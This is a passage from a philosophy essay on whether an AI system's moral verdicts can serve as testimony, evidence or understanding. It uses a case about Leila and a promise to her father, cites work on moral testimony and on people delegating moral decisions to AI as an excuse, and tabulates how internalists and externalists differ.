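Suppose the system is wrong this time, and Leila should have kept her promise. Having believed a reliable source may not excuse her. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, tentatively suggests that anyone who receives false moral testimony also has evidence against it, and that this evidence prevents the testimony from justifying the false belief. Leila's evidence might be what she knows about Noor. If so, she should at least consider whether the verdict fits it.

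People may also consult a system because it gives them an excuse. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants could involve an AI when deciding how much money to give someone. Those who did gave significantly less. People who were generally more considerate of others were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference is probably not due to selfish people choosing it. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it. An indifferent system may be especially convenient as an excuse because it will never object to being blamed.

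Internalists and externalists should disagree much more about what is happening in the system than about what Leila should do. They disagree most clearly about whether the system has moral understanding. Hills's definition of understanding requires judging that the moral claim is true, as well as having the relevant abilities. So if simple internalism extends to advice, an unmoved system could explain perfectly why Leila should tell her father without understanding why, and she could learn just as much from the explanation as if it did understand.

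| | A simple internalist should say | An externalist should say |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The verdict expresses no moral judgment, but if the system is reliable, it is still evidence of what Leila ought to do | The verdict may express a moral judgment, but it deserves no extra weight for that, because its weight depends on how reliable the system is |
| Trust | Leila can rely on the system, but it has no moral judgment to be sincere about | The system may be sincere if it has moral beliefs, but Leila should not count on it to mind if it misleads her |
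| Understanding | The system has none, however good its explanations, and if Leila accepts the verdict without being moved, she has not yet judged that she ought to act | The system may have some, and Leila may know what she ought to do without understanding why or wanting to do it |
| Responsibility | Leila answers for what she does and the developers for how they built and tested the system, which has made no moral judgment that anyone could blame it for | Leila and the developers answer for the same things, and a false moral judgment by the system would not be enough to make it a moral agent that anyone could blame |
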